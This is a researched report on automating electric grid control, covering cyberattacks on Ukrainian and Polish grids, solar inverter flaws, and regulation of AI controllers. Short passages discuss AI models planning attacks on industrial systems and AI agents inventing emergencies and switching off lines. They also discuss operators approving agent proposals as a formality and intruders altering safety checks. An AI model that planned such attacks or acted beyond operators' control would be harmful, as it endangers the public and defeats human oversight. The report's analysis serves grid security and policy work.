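Choi and colleagues hold that a person should approve every action with serious consequences. A slide in their earlier presentation reads "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI". Operators often have information that the software lacks, such as a crew's location or a plant's record of missing its schedule. Experts can also judge when a model is likely to be wrong. In a test at the US laboratory PNNL, experts' ratings predicted a grid model's behaviour in ways that its own confidence scores could not, according to CleanTechnica's *An electric grid that thinks ahead* (2024). Requiring approval also leaves a named person accountable for the decision.

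Critics reply that approval can become a formality. Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are harmful. An operator who catches half of the harmful proposals and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones lets ten harmful actions through and blocks 49 useful ones. Whether approval helps depends on these two rates, and none of the trials above measured them. Koster warns that people may also take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent.

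Supporters of human approval can answer that designers should leave operators room for judgement. Designers can present alternatives, as GridOptions does, and measure how many planted errors operators catch. Grid operators can also gain time to decide by reducing flows on vulnerable lines before a storm, an approach AEMO favours for unusual dangers.

The other view is that people should exercise judgement before and after an event rather than during it. Engineers set limits on what the software may do and test it within them, and auditors examine the results. Protection relays have always worked this way. When an operator must confirm switching by fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software, even a five-minute wait for approval can prolong an outage. Laws that assume close supervision may also fit new systems badly. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and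 Kolt (2026) argue that the EU's oversight rules are ill-suited to agents designed to work largely without people.

Engineers can test only for the dangers they think of. An audit of results would have exposed the turbine settings in South Australia and the relay settings in Spain only after the blackouts. Gardhouse and colleagues add that occasional monitoring does not give regulators the means to intervene when an agent goes wrong.

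Real-time approval would not have prevented those failures either, since the operators had only seconds to act and did not know about the settings. Defenders of oversight by design can also point out that smaller disturbances expose bad settings if someone reads the records. Capping how much demand or generation the software may disconnect at once can limit the damage from unforeseen problems.

Operator approval makes sense for decisions such as next-day switching, where operators have at least several minutes and an independent source of information. For faster decisions, approval gives operators little real control, and the effort is better spent on limits, tests and audits. Texas needed both approaches, with engineers and managers writing the load-shedding procedure in advance and operators deciding how much load to cut and when.

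### Practical measures

Under **staged authority**, operators first use the software as an adviser and let it act alone only after it has performed well in that role, as NSTAR did with FLISR. The trial has to be long because, even if operators review 300 proposals and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful proposals could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Three hundred calm days also provide little evidence of how the software would perform in an ice storm, so it should return to advisory mode when conditions move outside the tested range.

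A manual fallback is useful only if staff have tried it. A utility could switch off its automatic reserve system for an hour on a quiet day and have operators phone the plants. If each call takes three minutes, one person needs an hour to make 20 calls. The test would show whether that is fast enough and whether the phone numbers are correct.

Drills can replace some of the practice that automation removes. They should include obvious failures and silent ones, such as a frozen alarm screen or a recommendation based on an old network map. Trainers can record how long operators take to notice the errors and how many they miss. Those figures would fill the largest gap in the evidence on AI advice.

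Readable logs let an auditor reconstruct a decision. They should record the data the software received, the options it offered, the operator's choice and how long the operator took to decide. If a plan takes two minutes to read and operators usually approve such plans in four seconds, they are not reviewing them.

**Extra staff for storms** can matter more than faster software. Suppose decisions reach one operator at random and take five minutes each on average. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, the average wait before the operator starts on a decision is:

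average wait = 5 minutes × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of time the operator is busy. With six decisions an hour, the operator is busy half the time and the average wait is 5 minutes. The wait rises to 15 minutes with nine decisions an hour and 55 minutes with 11. At 12 or more, the queue keeps growing. A second operator sharing the queue would cut the wait at 11 decisions an hour from 55 minutes to less than two, if the two can work independently. Forecasters usually predict major storms days ahead, which gives managers time to bring in the second operator.

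## Cyberattacks on automated grid control

Operators can supervise automatic control only if the readings on their screens are genuine and nobody else is sending commands. Remote control makes both harder to guarantee. A circuit breaker opens when it receives a valid command, whoever sent it, so an intruder can cut power through the same connection that the control room uses to restore it.

Automation also increases the number of devices that one intrusion can reach. An inverter manufacturer's servers may connect to hundreds of thousands of rooftop solar systems so the company can update software and owners can check their systems' output. Installers and aggregators often have remote access too. The N-1 rule offers limited protection because it prepares the grid for one failure at a time, and an attacker can cause many at once.

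### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian distribution companies and cut power to over 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government security team ICS-CERT. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, reports that one company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours. The attackers also disabled computers and flooded a call centre so that customers could not report outages, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE.

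Staff switched to manual operation and went to the substations to restore power. If a crew needs 30 minutes to reach and reconnect each substation, five crews can restore 30 in three hours. But the companies were still working under "constrained operations" about two months later, according to the US statement quoted in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages*.

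In December 2016 another attack shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv. Part of the city lost power for about an hour, until staff switched the equipment back on by hand.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, a cyberattack hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes how the attackers damaged the controllers that link each site to its distribution company. The companies lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating power.

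The attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. CERT Polska concluded that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The attackers also disabled protection relays in two cases. This had no reported effect on customers, but a short circuit there could have lasted longer, until a more distant relay disconnected it.

The same attackers targeted two combined heat and power plants. At the larger one, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked malware designed to destroy data. At the smaller one, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that staff restored the plant quickly and no customer lost heat or electricity.

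The plant's staff at first blamed a contractor because maintenance was under way. At about 7:30 am, they began resetting the damaged controllers and reloading the programs from backups, while the attackers were still in the network. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' records, and the investigation then took more than three months.

Investigators traced the intrusion to a wind farm. The farm and the plant shared a private mobile network managed by a distribution company, and the network's settings let any device on it contact any other. An intrusion at one small site could therefore spread to an unrelated plant. CERT Polska found that this arrangement was common in Poland.

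### Security flaws in solar equipment

Eight months before the Polish attacks, *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the industry association SolarPower Europe commissioned from the consultancy DNV, found no significant attack on solar infrastructure, though researchers had already shown that one was possible. In March 2025 the security company Forescout disclosed 46 new vulnerabilities in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. These were three of the six suppliers it had examined, all among the world's ten largest.

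*Critical Flaws in Solar Inverters* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes flaws, some of which could have let an attacker take over customers' accounts or run commands on a manufacturer's servers. Forescout says an attacker could have controlled an entire fleet of inverters and switched them on and off together. The manufacturers have fixed all the flaws.

Those fixes do not remove the underlying weakness. Forescout also catalogued 93 older vulnerabilities in solar equipment, of which 38% were in monitoring devices, 25% in manufacturers' servers and only 15% in inverters. A manufacturer can fix a flaw in its own server for every customer at once, but a single intrusion can also do the most damage there.

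### How much generation an attacker would need to control

Forescout sells security products, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious. It cites earlier research that a sudden loss of 4.5 GW would lower Europe's frequency to 49 Hz, where load shedding starts. That is less than 2% of Europe's roughly 270 GW of solar capacity, but panels rarely all run at full output. At 30% output, an attacker would need to shut down nearly 6% of them, and at night there would be no solar output to cut.

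Other estimates vary widely, partly because the grids differ in size.

| Case | Grid | Sudden loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Forescout | Europe | 4.5 GW | Load shedding |
| Simulations for SolarPower Europe | Continental Europe | 3 GW | "Significant implications", with details withheld for security |
| Two French nuclear units trip, 2023 | Continental Europe | 2.66 GW | Frequency falls to about 49.88 Hz, no load shedding |
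| Simulation by Hui and colleagues | One Australian state | About 0.2 GW | Load shedding at vulnerable midday hours |

The French case is the best reason for doubt because it actually happened. If frequency started at 50 Hz and fell by the same amount per gigawatt lost as in that case, it would reach 49 Hz after a loss of about 22 GW. The true figure is lower because reserves run out, but a loss of 3 GW would probably not cause load shedding through low frequency alone.

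SolarPower Europe is more concerned about voltage. If many inverters suddenly changed how much reactive power they absorbed or supplied, voltage could swing fast enough to trip other plants. The study does not establish how well existing controls would counteract this. Spain's blackout provides some support for the concern, because it followed a loss of generation about as large as the French one. The danger therefore depends on the location of the plants and the state of the grid as well as the total number of gigawatts.

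Smaller grids are easier to destabilise. In *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, Hui, Karumba and colleagues (2025) used a year of market data from an Australian state where demand was roughly 2.4 to 3.2 GW in the vulnerable hours. They criticised earlier studies for ignoring inertia, which may have exaggerated the threat. They included inertia and still found that losing about an eighth of the state's rooftop solar output could trigger load shedding at certain times. Reserves there are sized for accidents such as a power plant failure and do not rise with solar output.

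In that state, the first stage of load shedding disconnects 15% of demand, or about 0.4 GW, which is more than the simulated loss but not a general blackout. Hui and colleagues also acknowledge that they could only estimate how much inertia customers' own machines provide, that defenders might detect an attacker coordinating so many devices, and that an attacker probably could not reuse the same devices. They suggest holding more reserve when solar output is high, which would cost money every sunny day.

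### Separate networks and local limits

Separating networks limits how far an intruder can go. Polish distribution companies generally require wind and solar sites to communicate with the companies' control systems over a simple serial link. The link carries a limited set of messages and makes it harder to attack the control room from a site. The private mobile network created another route between sites. CERT Polska now recommends blocking traffic between devices that do not need to communicate, monitoring the rest, and trusting such a network no more than the internet if the plant cannot check its security.

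Disconnecting control systems from outside networks also removes useful connections. An engineer may have to drive to a site to diagnose a fault, and control room operators may lose readings that would help them notice an error. A one-way link partly solves this by sending measurements out while letting no commands in. It suits plants that need monitoring but don't have to respond to outside instructions.

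Limits built into a device can reduce the harm from malicious commands that get through. Suppose an intruder orders 100,000 inverters, each producing 5 kW, to switch off. Without a limit, the grid loses 500 MW at once. If the limit makes each inverter reduce its output steadily over ten minutes, the grid loses 50 MW a minute, which gives other plants time to respond. A genuine emergency order would also take ten minutes to carry out, but this is often acceptable because inverters respond to frequency and voltage by themselves.

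A limit provides little protection if the same remote connection can change it. DNV assumed that anyone with remote access to a solar installation could alter its settings and software, because it had seen weak access controls at the sites it assessed. The limit therefore needs to be built into separate hardware or require a technician on site to change it. Correcting a bad setting, like the one that disconnected many of South Australia's home batteries in 2022, would then mean visiting every house. A safety check on an AI agent has the same weakness if an intruder can alter it.

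### Signed updates

Manufacturers can protect software updates with a digital signature, a code calculated from the file with a secret key. The device checks the code with a matching public key and rejects the file if anyone has changed it. Some of the controllers that attackers damaged in Poland had this feature, but it was off by default and nobody had turned it on. Even if it had been on, it might not have stopped the attack. CERT Polska notes that a flaw, since fixed, allowed attackers to bypass it.

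A signature proves where an update came from but doesn't prove that the update is safe. An intruder who controls the manufacturer's systems, or a manufacturer acting under government pressure, may be able to sign a harmful update. SolarPower Europe rates the risk of harmful updates made with a manufacturer's cooperation as high, even after accounting for existing EU rules.

Releasing updates in stages reduces the risk from a harmful update. If one reached 300,000 inverters of 5 kW at once, it could disable 1,500 MW, while a trial on 1% of them would put only 15 MW at risk. However, when an update fixes a dangerous flaw, the delay leaves the other 99% exposed for longer. Old equipment may get no fixes at all, and Hui and colleagues project that 40% of Australia's inverters will be more than 15 years old by 2045.

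### Manual fallback and storms

Some attacks will succeed despite these measures. Geller (2026) reports in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* that the US government has shifted its strategy from prevention towards resilience. For a grid, resilience means keeping equipment that people can operate on site, backups that an intruder cannot reach, and enough trained staff to use both.

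Manual fallback works much better for substations than for rooftop solar. If each of South Australia's 350,000 solar homes needed a half-hour visit, 500 technicians working eight hours a day would take about 44 days to reach them all. The state could raise the voltage on local lines to switch off many inverters, but it has no equally quick way to restore their software. As a grid relies more on small devices, its recovery depends more on restoring a trustworthy remote connection to them.

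During an attack, a utility may want to cut its communications to stop the intruder. Doing so during a storm also disables much of the automation that restores power, including central FLISR software. In the earlier example of a 2,000-customer line, losing FLISR roughly quadruples the customer-minutes lost, unless crews do the switching by hand. If 20 such lines fail, the extra loss is about 5.4 million customer-minutes.

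Other systems change their behaviour when they lose contact. If 50,000 South Australian homes on flexible limits were each exporting 4 kW when the utility disconnected the server, they would fall back to 1.5 kW each, cutting supply to the grid by 125 MW. Staggering the fallback would make the change easier to manage. Operators could also no longer order further reductions remotely, and they would lose many of the readings that show where the storm has caused damage.

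Local automation, such as protection relays, recloser loops and inverters' voltage curves, keeps working when a utility disconnects its central control system, which is a strong argument for keeping it even where the central system performs better on an ordinary day. Utilities can also plan to disconnect in stages, starting with suppliers' remote access and office networks and cutting the links to switches only if the intruder has reached them. Managers should decide in advance who can give that order, because disconnecting guards against a possible attack but is certain to delay restoring power.

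### How AI changes attack and defence

In August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) jointly warned about attackers using AI-generated code against a widely used family of Siemens industrial controllers. The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools, according to SecurityWeek.

Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that the attackers were looking for exposed equipment and developing their tools. This is serious, but it is not evidence that AI has caused a blackout. According to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, Siemens responded that the warning described new ways to exploit badly configured or insecurely operated controllers, but no new vulnerabilities in the controllers themselves. The Polish sites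 had similar weaknesses, including factory-set passwords. AI makes such mistakes more dangerous because attackers can search for them faster, but the remedy is still to configure and operate the equipment securely.

AI models can also plan attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan an attack. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while the best US model with downloadable weights succeeded in 5%. Frenos did not name the models, and planning an attack is easier than carrying one out on a real grid. But even a failed attempt can do harm, because some industrial equipment malfunctions when it receives unexpected traffic.

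Defenders are using the same abilities. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL researchers used the company's Claude model to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than the work would otherwise have taken. Energy Department officials say AI also helps them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a test environment for language models and AI agents in power systems.

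Finding a weakness faster helps a utility only if someone can fix it. An attacker can try a new tool immediately, but a utility must test a repair first and may have to take equipment out of service to install it. Many utilities are also short of staff and money. AI could therefore favour attackers for some time, even if both sides have equally good models.

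## Rules on who may control the grid

A harmful command can come from an intruder or from software that a utility bought and installed in good faith. Grid law has long covered people and fixed devices, but it hardly addresses software that learns. North American standards require certification for control room operators and engineering reviews for automatic schemes, but they were not written with AI in mind. The European Union has a law written for AI, but its main duties for grid software do not start until December 2027.

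### Certified operators and reviewed schemes in North America

NERC's standards have been binding in the United States since 2007, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. Its critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards cover security.

| Standard | What it requires | What it leaves open for learned software |
|---|---|---|
| PER-003, operator credentials | Certified people in real-time control room positions | Any test of competence for software that does the same work |
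| PRC-006, automatic load shedding | A design that planners simulate and reassess at least every five years | How to assess a controller that changes between studies |
| PRC-012, remedial action schemes | An outside review before a new or functionally modified scheme enters service | Whether retraining counts as a modification |
| CIP-004, access to control systems | Training and a background check for each person | How to vet an AI agent |
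| CIP-010, software changes | A record of approved software, and authorisation for each change | Whether the record has to include a model's weights |

Control room operators earn their certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training. A trainee may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who remains responsible for it. This supervision rule is the closest the standards come to a rule for AI advice, since it lets someone unqualified help while a qualified person is responsible for the result. But it assumes the supervisor can follow what the trainee is doing, which is much harder with a neural network.

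Planners must show by simulation that automatic load shedding can stop a fall in frequency when supply is short by up to 25% of demand. Another standard, EOP-011, requires plans for manual load shedding. NERC tightened it after Winter Storm Uri, so the plans must now account for the gas facilities that power plants depend on.

Remedial action schemes get the closest scrutiny. The reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees a wide area, as MISO did in 2003, normally has up to four months to review each scheme. The owner must resolve any problems the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on. The owner must also test the scheme periodically and analyse its operations and failures.

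All these standards cover only the high-voltage grid, because federal law excludes local distribution. State regulators are therefore largely responsible for FLISR, home batteries and most microgrids. That boundary made more sense when local devices were too small to affect the wider grid. Utility Dive's *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (2026) reports that Google is expanding a virtual power plant in PJM's area to more than 1 GW, as much as a large conventional plant.

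### Why learned software fits these rules badly

Under PRC-012, a change to the logic of a remedial action scheme is a functional modification unless it corrects an error. A vendor might retrain the model in such a scheme every month. If new weights count as new logic, each version needs a review of up to four months, during which the vendor could release three or more newer versions. If new weights do not count, the scheme's behaviour could change without anyone outside the company reviewing it.

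A utility can avoid this by freezing the model's weights after training. The model is then a fixed file, which staff can record, test and approve like any other program. But it can no longer adapt, and the utility may have bought it for that ability.

Freezing a model's weights does not make them interpretable, so a reviewer must rely mainly on test results. The standards do not specify how many simulated storms are enough or what error rate is acceptable.

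*AI in the Control Room*, published by the training company HSI, raises similar problems with the CIP standards, such as who approves a model, how a utility checks its accuracy against the physics of the grid, and how staff track updates. NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024, but it is only advice, so auditors cannot penalise a utility for ignoring it. In February 2026 the CIP standards still contained nothing for or against AI, according to Tom Alrich, who has written about them since 2013.

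### Whether AI agents should ever have access

Alrich describes a discussion among grid security specialists about how to extend the CIP standards to AI. Some suggested treating an agent roughly as a vetted employee under CIP-004, with full electronic access to control systems. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* he rejects this and argues that an AI agent should never control or monitor the high-voltage grid.

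He argues that a language model is too complex for anyone to audit, so nobody can establish beforehand that an agent will not invent an emergency and switch off a line. He adds that if the agent does misbehave, the supplier cannot trace the cause and fix it permanently. The supplier can only add a control that blocks that particular behaviour, and the same problem may return in a slightly different form.

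Alrich does not object to an agent that only advises an authorised person, who then decides whether to act. The CIP standards apply to systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes, and he thinks they do not cover such an agent.

The proposal to vet AI agents like staff looks weak. A background check covers seven years of criminal history, and a model has no equivalent. An update can also change a model's behavior far more suddenly than a person's character changes. An agent fits better under the rules for software, with a fixed version and a short list of permitted commands.

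Alrich's standard of "100% certainty" is too strict, because no part of a grid meets it. Relays trip healthy lines, and experienced operators make mistakes. Most of his examples of AI doing harm came from asking Google's AI, and they include a fatal crash, a fake legal case and a racist chatbot, but nothing from a power grid. Ordinary software can also limit an agent even if nobody understands the model inside it, as the approval layer built by Mylonas and colleagues did in tests. An agent that can only read measurements is far less dangerous than one that can open breakers, although a monitor that misses an alarm can also do harm, as happened in Ohio in 2003.

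His exception for advice is also less safe than it looks, because if operators approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent in effect controls the grid.

Agents still fail at fairly routine grid studies, so it is sensible to keep them away from live switching for now. Alrich's reasons do not justify keeping them away permanently, and they apply much less to a small neural network whose properties engineers can prove.

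### When the EU AI Act covers grid software

The EU AI Act reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a system can qualify as high-risk by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain other EU laws regulate, or by having a use listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses include safety components for managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and for supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

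Whether grid software is high-risk therefore depends on what "safety component" means. The Act's 2024 text defines it as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, an explanatory recital narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function.

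| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned load shedding | Yes | It exists to protect the grid from collapse |
| Demand forecast for scheduling plants | No | It supports ordinary operation, and people or other programs act on it |
| Learned controller that reroutes power | Unclear | It prevents overloads, but it is also part of running the grid |
| AI agent that prepares outage studies | Usually not | An engineer checks the study before anyone switches equipment |

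These classifications are interpretations, since no court has yet ruled on the duties. The third case matters most because research on learned control has gone furthest in rerouting. A company trying to avoid the duties could describe its controller as a tool for saving money, even if the same switching also prevented blackouts.

Picault and Goubet of RTE read the law more broadly. They write that power grids, as critical infrastructure, must comply with the Act and "therefore" need human oversight. Designing an agent for human oversight is prudent, but the oversight article applies only to high-risk systems, and much of the software on a grid will not be high-risk.

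The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses on the Annex III list, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). ComplexDiscovery gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the list, including those for electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Grid companies therefore have 16 more months to prepare, and the high-risk duties do not apply this winter to any learned controller they might try.

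### What human oversight means for an action that takes under a second

Article 14 of the Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Depending on the circumstances, the people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs of malfunction and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The company using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

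Nobody can carry out most of the oversight described in Article 14 during an event that lasts half a second. If a learned controller disconnects 500 MW of demand 0.25 seconds after a fault, an operator cannot disregard the decision and can reverse it only by reconnecting customers afterwards. Read literally, Article 14 might seem to rule out such a controller.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably does not rule out grid controllers that act too fast for a person to intervene. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context, and the abilities the article lists for human overseers are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". A grid operator could argue that people can oversee a fast controller effectively before it acts. Operators could see whether the controller was armed, what conditions would trigger it and how much demand it could disconnect, and they could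 switch it off when a storm took the grid outside the controller's tested range.

The duty to provide a safe stop is harder to meet because a grid is unsafe without load shedding, whereas a robot is usually safe once it stops moving. If an operator disabled the learned controller, an older scheme with fixed thresholds would have to take over immediately. Utilities would therefore have to maintain both. That costs money, but it is also good engineering, since the fixed relays would still work if the learned controller failed.

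Agents are a poorer fit because their possible actions are harder to list in advance. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. Those assumptions hold reasonably well for a load-shedding controller with frozen weights, but not for an agent that chooses its own tools and plans a long series of steps.

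### Voluntary guidance and New York's audit

Until the EU's duties start, the most specific advice comes from security agencies. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partners from the United States and six allied countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Its firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they can invent plausible but false information.

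For AI in general, the agencies recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They want every AI-enabled process to have conventional automation or manual control as a fallback. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access to the network. No person can be in the loop for sub-second control, so the advice on human involvement amounts to keeping conventional relays for that task.

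The agencies also want companies to list all their AI components. This may be hard because some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models, and suppliers are building AI into their devices, including models that predict grid frequency. A utility could therefore own an AI system without meaning to buy one. CISA and its partners advise buyers to demand details from suppliers and keep the ability to switch AI features off.

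The guidance is voluntary, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful utility would have done. It acknowledges that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety certification that industrial equipment needs.

New York requires utilities to disclose how they use AI. Walton reports that state regulators opened an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026. The utilities must report twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). They must explain how they use AI and whether each system is generative or uses classical machine learning. National Grid said it would provide this inventory.

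This lets a regulator see the AI used on local networks, which NERC's standards do not cover. But the type of model doesn't reliably show how dangerous a system is. A classical model that can open switches on a thousand lines could do more harm than a generative chatbot that drafts letters to customers. Regulators would learn more by also asking what equipment each system can operate, whether a person has to confirm its actions and how staff can turn it off.

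### Automated dispatch in Australia and China

Australia has used automated dispatch for decades without special rules on AI. Software at the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) calculates new targets for power plants every five minutes and sends them electronically. Under the National Electricity Rules, a plant's owner must comply with these instructions unless it reasonably believes that doing so would endanger the public or risk serious damage to equipment. This duty applies whether or not a person at AEMO looked at the instruction first.

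China's 1993 dispatch regulations rely more on the dispatcher. Control room staff need a certificate to work, and plants and lower-level control centres must obey dispatchers' orders. Anyone who thinks an order is wrong must report this to the dispatcher who issued it, who then decides whether to uphold it. If software issued the order, this procedure works only if a dispatcher is available who understands the order well enough to overrule it. The Australian rule avoids this problem because the person at the plant can refuse.

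### Who answers for a wrong automatic action

Regulators usually pursue the company that owns or runs the equipment, even if a vendor wrote the software or an employee chose the setting. The clearest decided case comes from South Australia's 2016 blackout, in which wind turbines disconnected after reaching a preset limit on repeated voltage dips. In December 2020 the Federal Court of Australia ordered the owner of the Snowtown 2 wind farm to pay A$1 million for operating its turbines with protection settings that AEMO and ElectraNet had not approved.

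The penalty was for the missing approval, not for causing the blackout. An owner therefore cannot rely on the manufacturer's settings alone, even when the turbines work as designed. An owner using learned software would have to establish what the approval covers, since a later update could change the behaviour AEMO had agreed to.

In February 2008, an engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled two layers of protection while diagnosing a faulty switch, and the short circuit that followed led to a blackout affecting nearly a million customers. The company, not the engineer, agreed to pay $25 million in a 2009 settlement.

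Customers have a hard time recovering their losses from outages. Many US utilities are liable only if they were grossly negligent. A New York grocery chain proved gross negligence after the city's 1977 blackout, when a Consolidated Edison operator failed to shed load in time despite urging from the state power pool. The state's highest court upheld the verdict in *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981). In Texas, customers who lost power in Winter Storm Uri cannot sue ERCOT for damages because the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that the grid operator has sovereign immunity.

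Keeping a person in charge of load shedding does not necessarily protect a utility from liability. The *Food Pageant* case concerned a person who acted too slowly, and a utility that left load shedding to an operator when reliable automatic equipment was available might face a similar claim.

Software vendors are harder to hold accountable than grid operators. NERC's standards do not bind a company merely because it sells software to a grid operator, and supply contracts often cap the damages a utility can recover. In the EU, a new product liability directive will make manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, in products sold after 9 December 2026. It can cover defects caused by later updates or learning that the manufacturer controls. Under the directive, a family could claim for a house that burned down, but businesses could not claim for lost production alone.

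AI agents could involve several vendors. One company might train the language model, another build the agent and a third supply the grid model, while the utility sets the permissions and an operator approves the action. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem and argue that agents leave each company knowing even less about the others' work. To pass on any of the cost of a mistake, a utility would have to show who made it, which is difficult without the audit trails that most utilities still lack.
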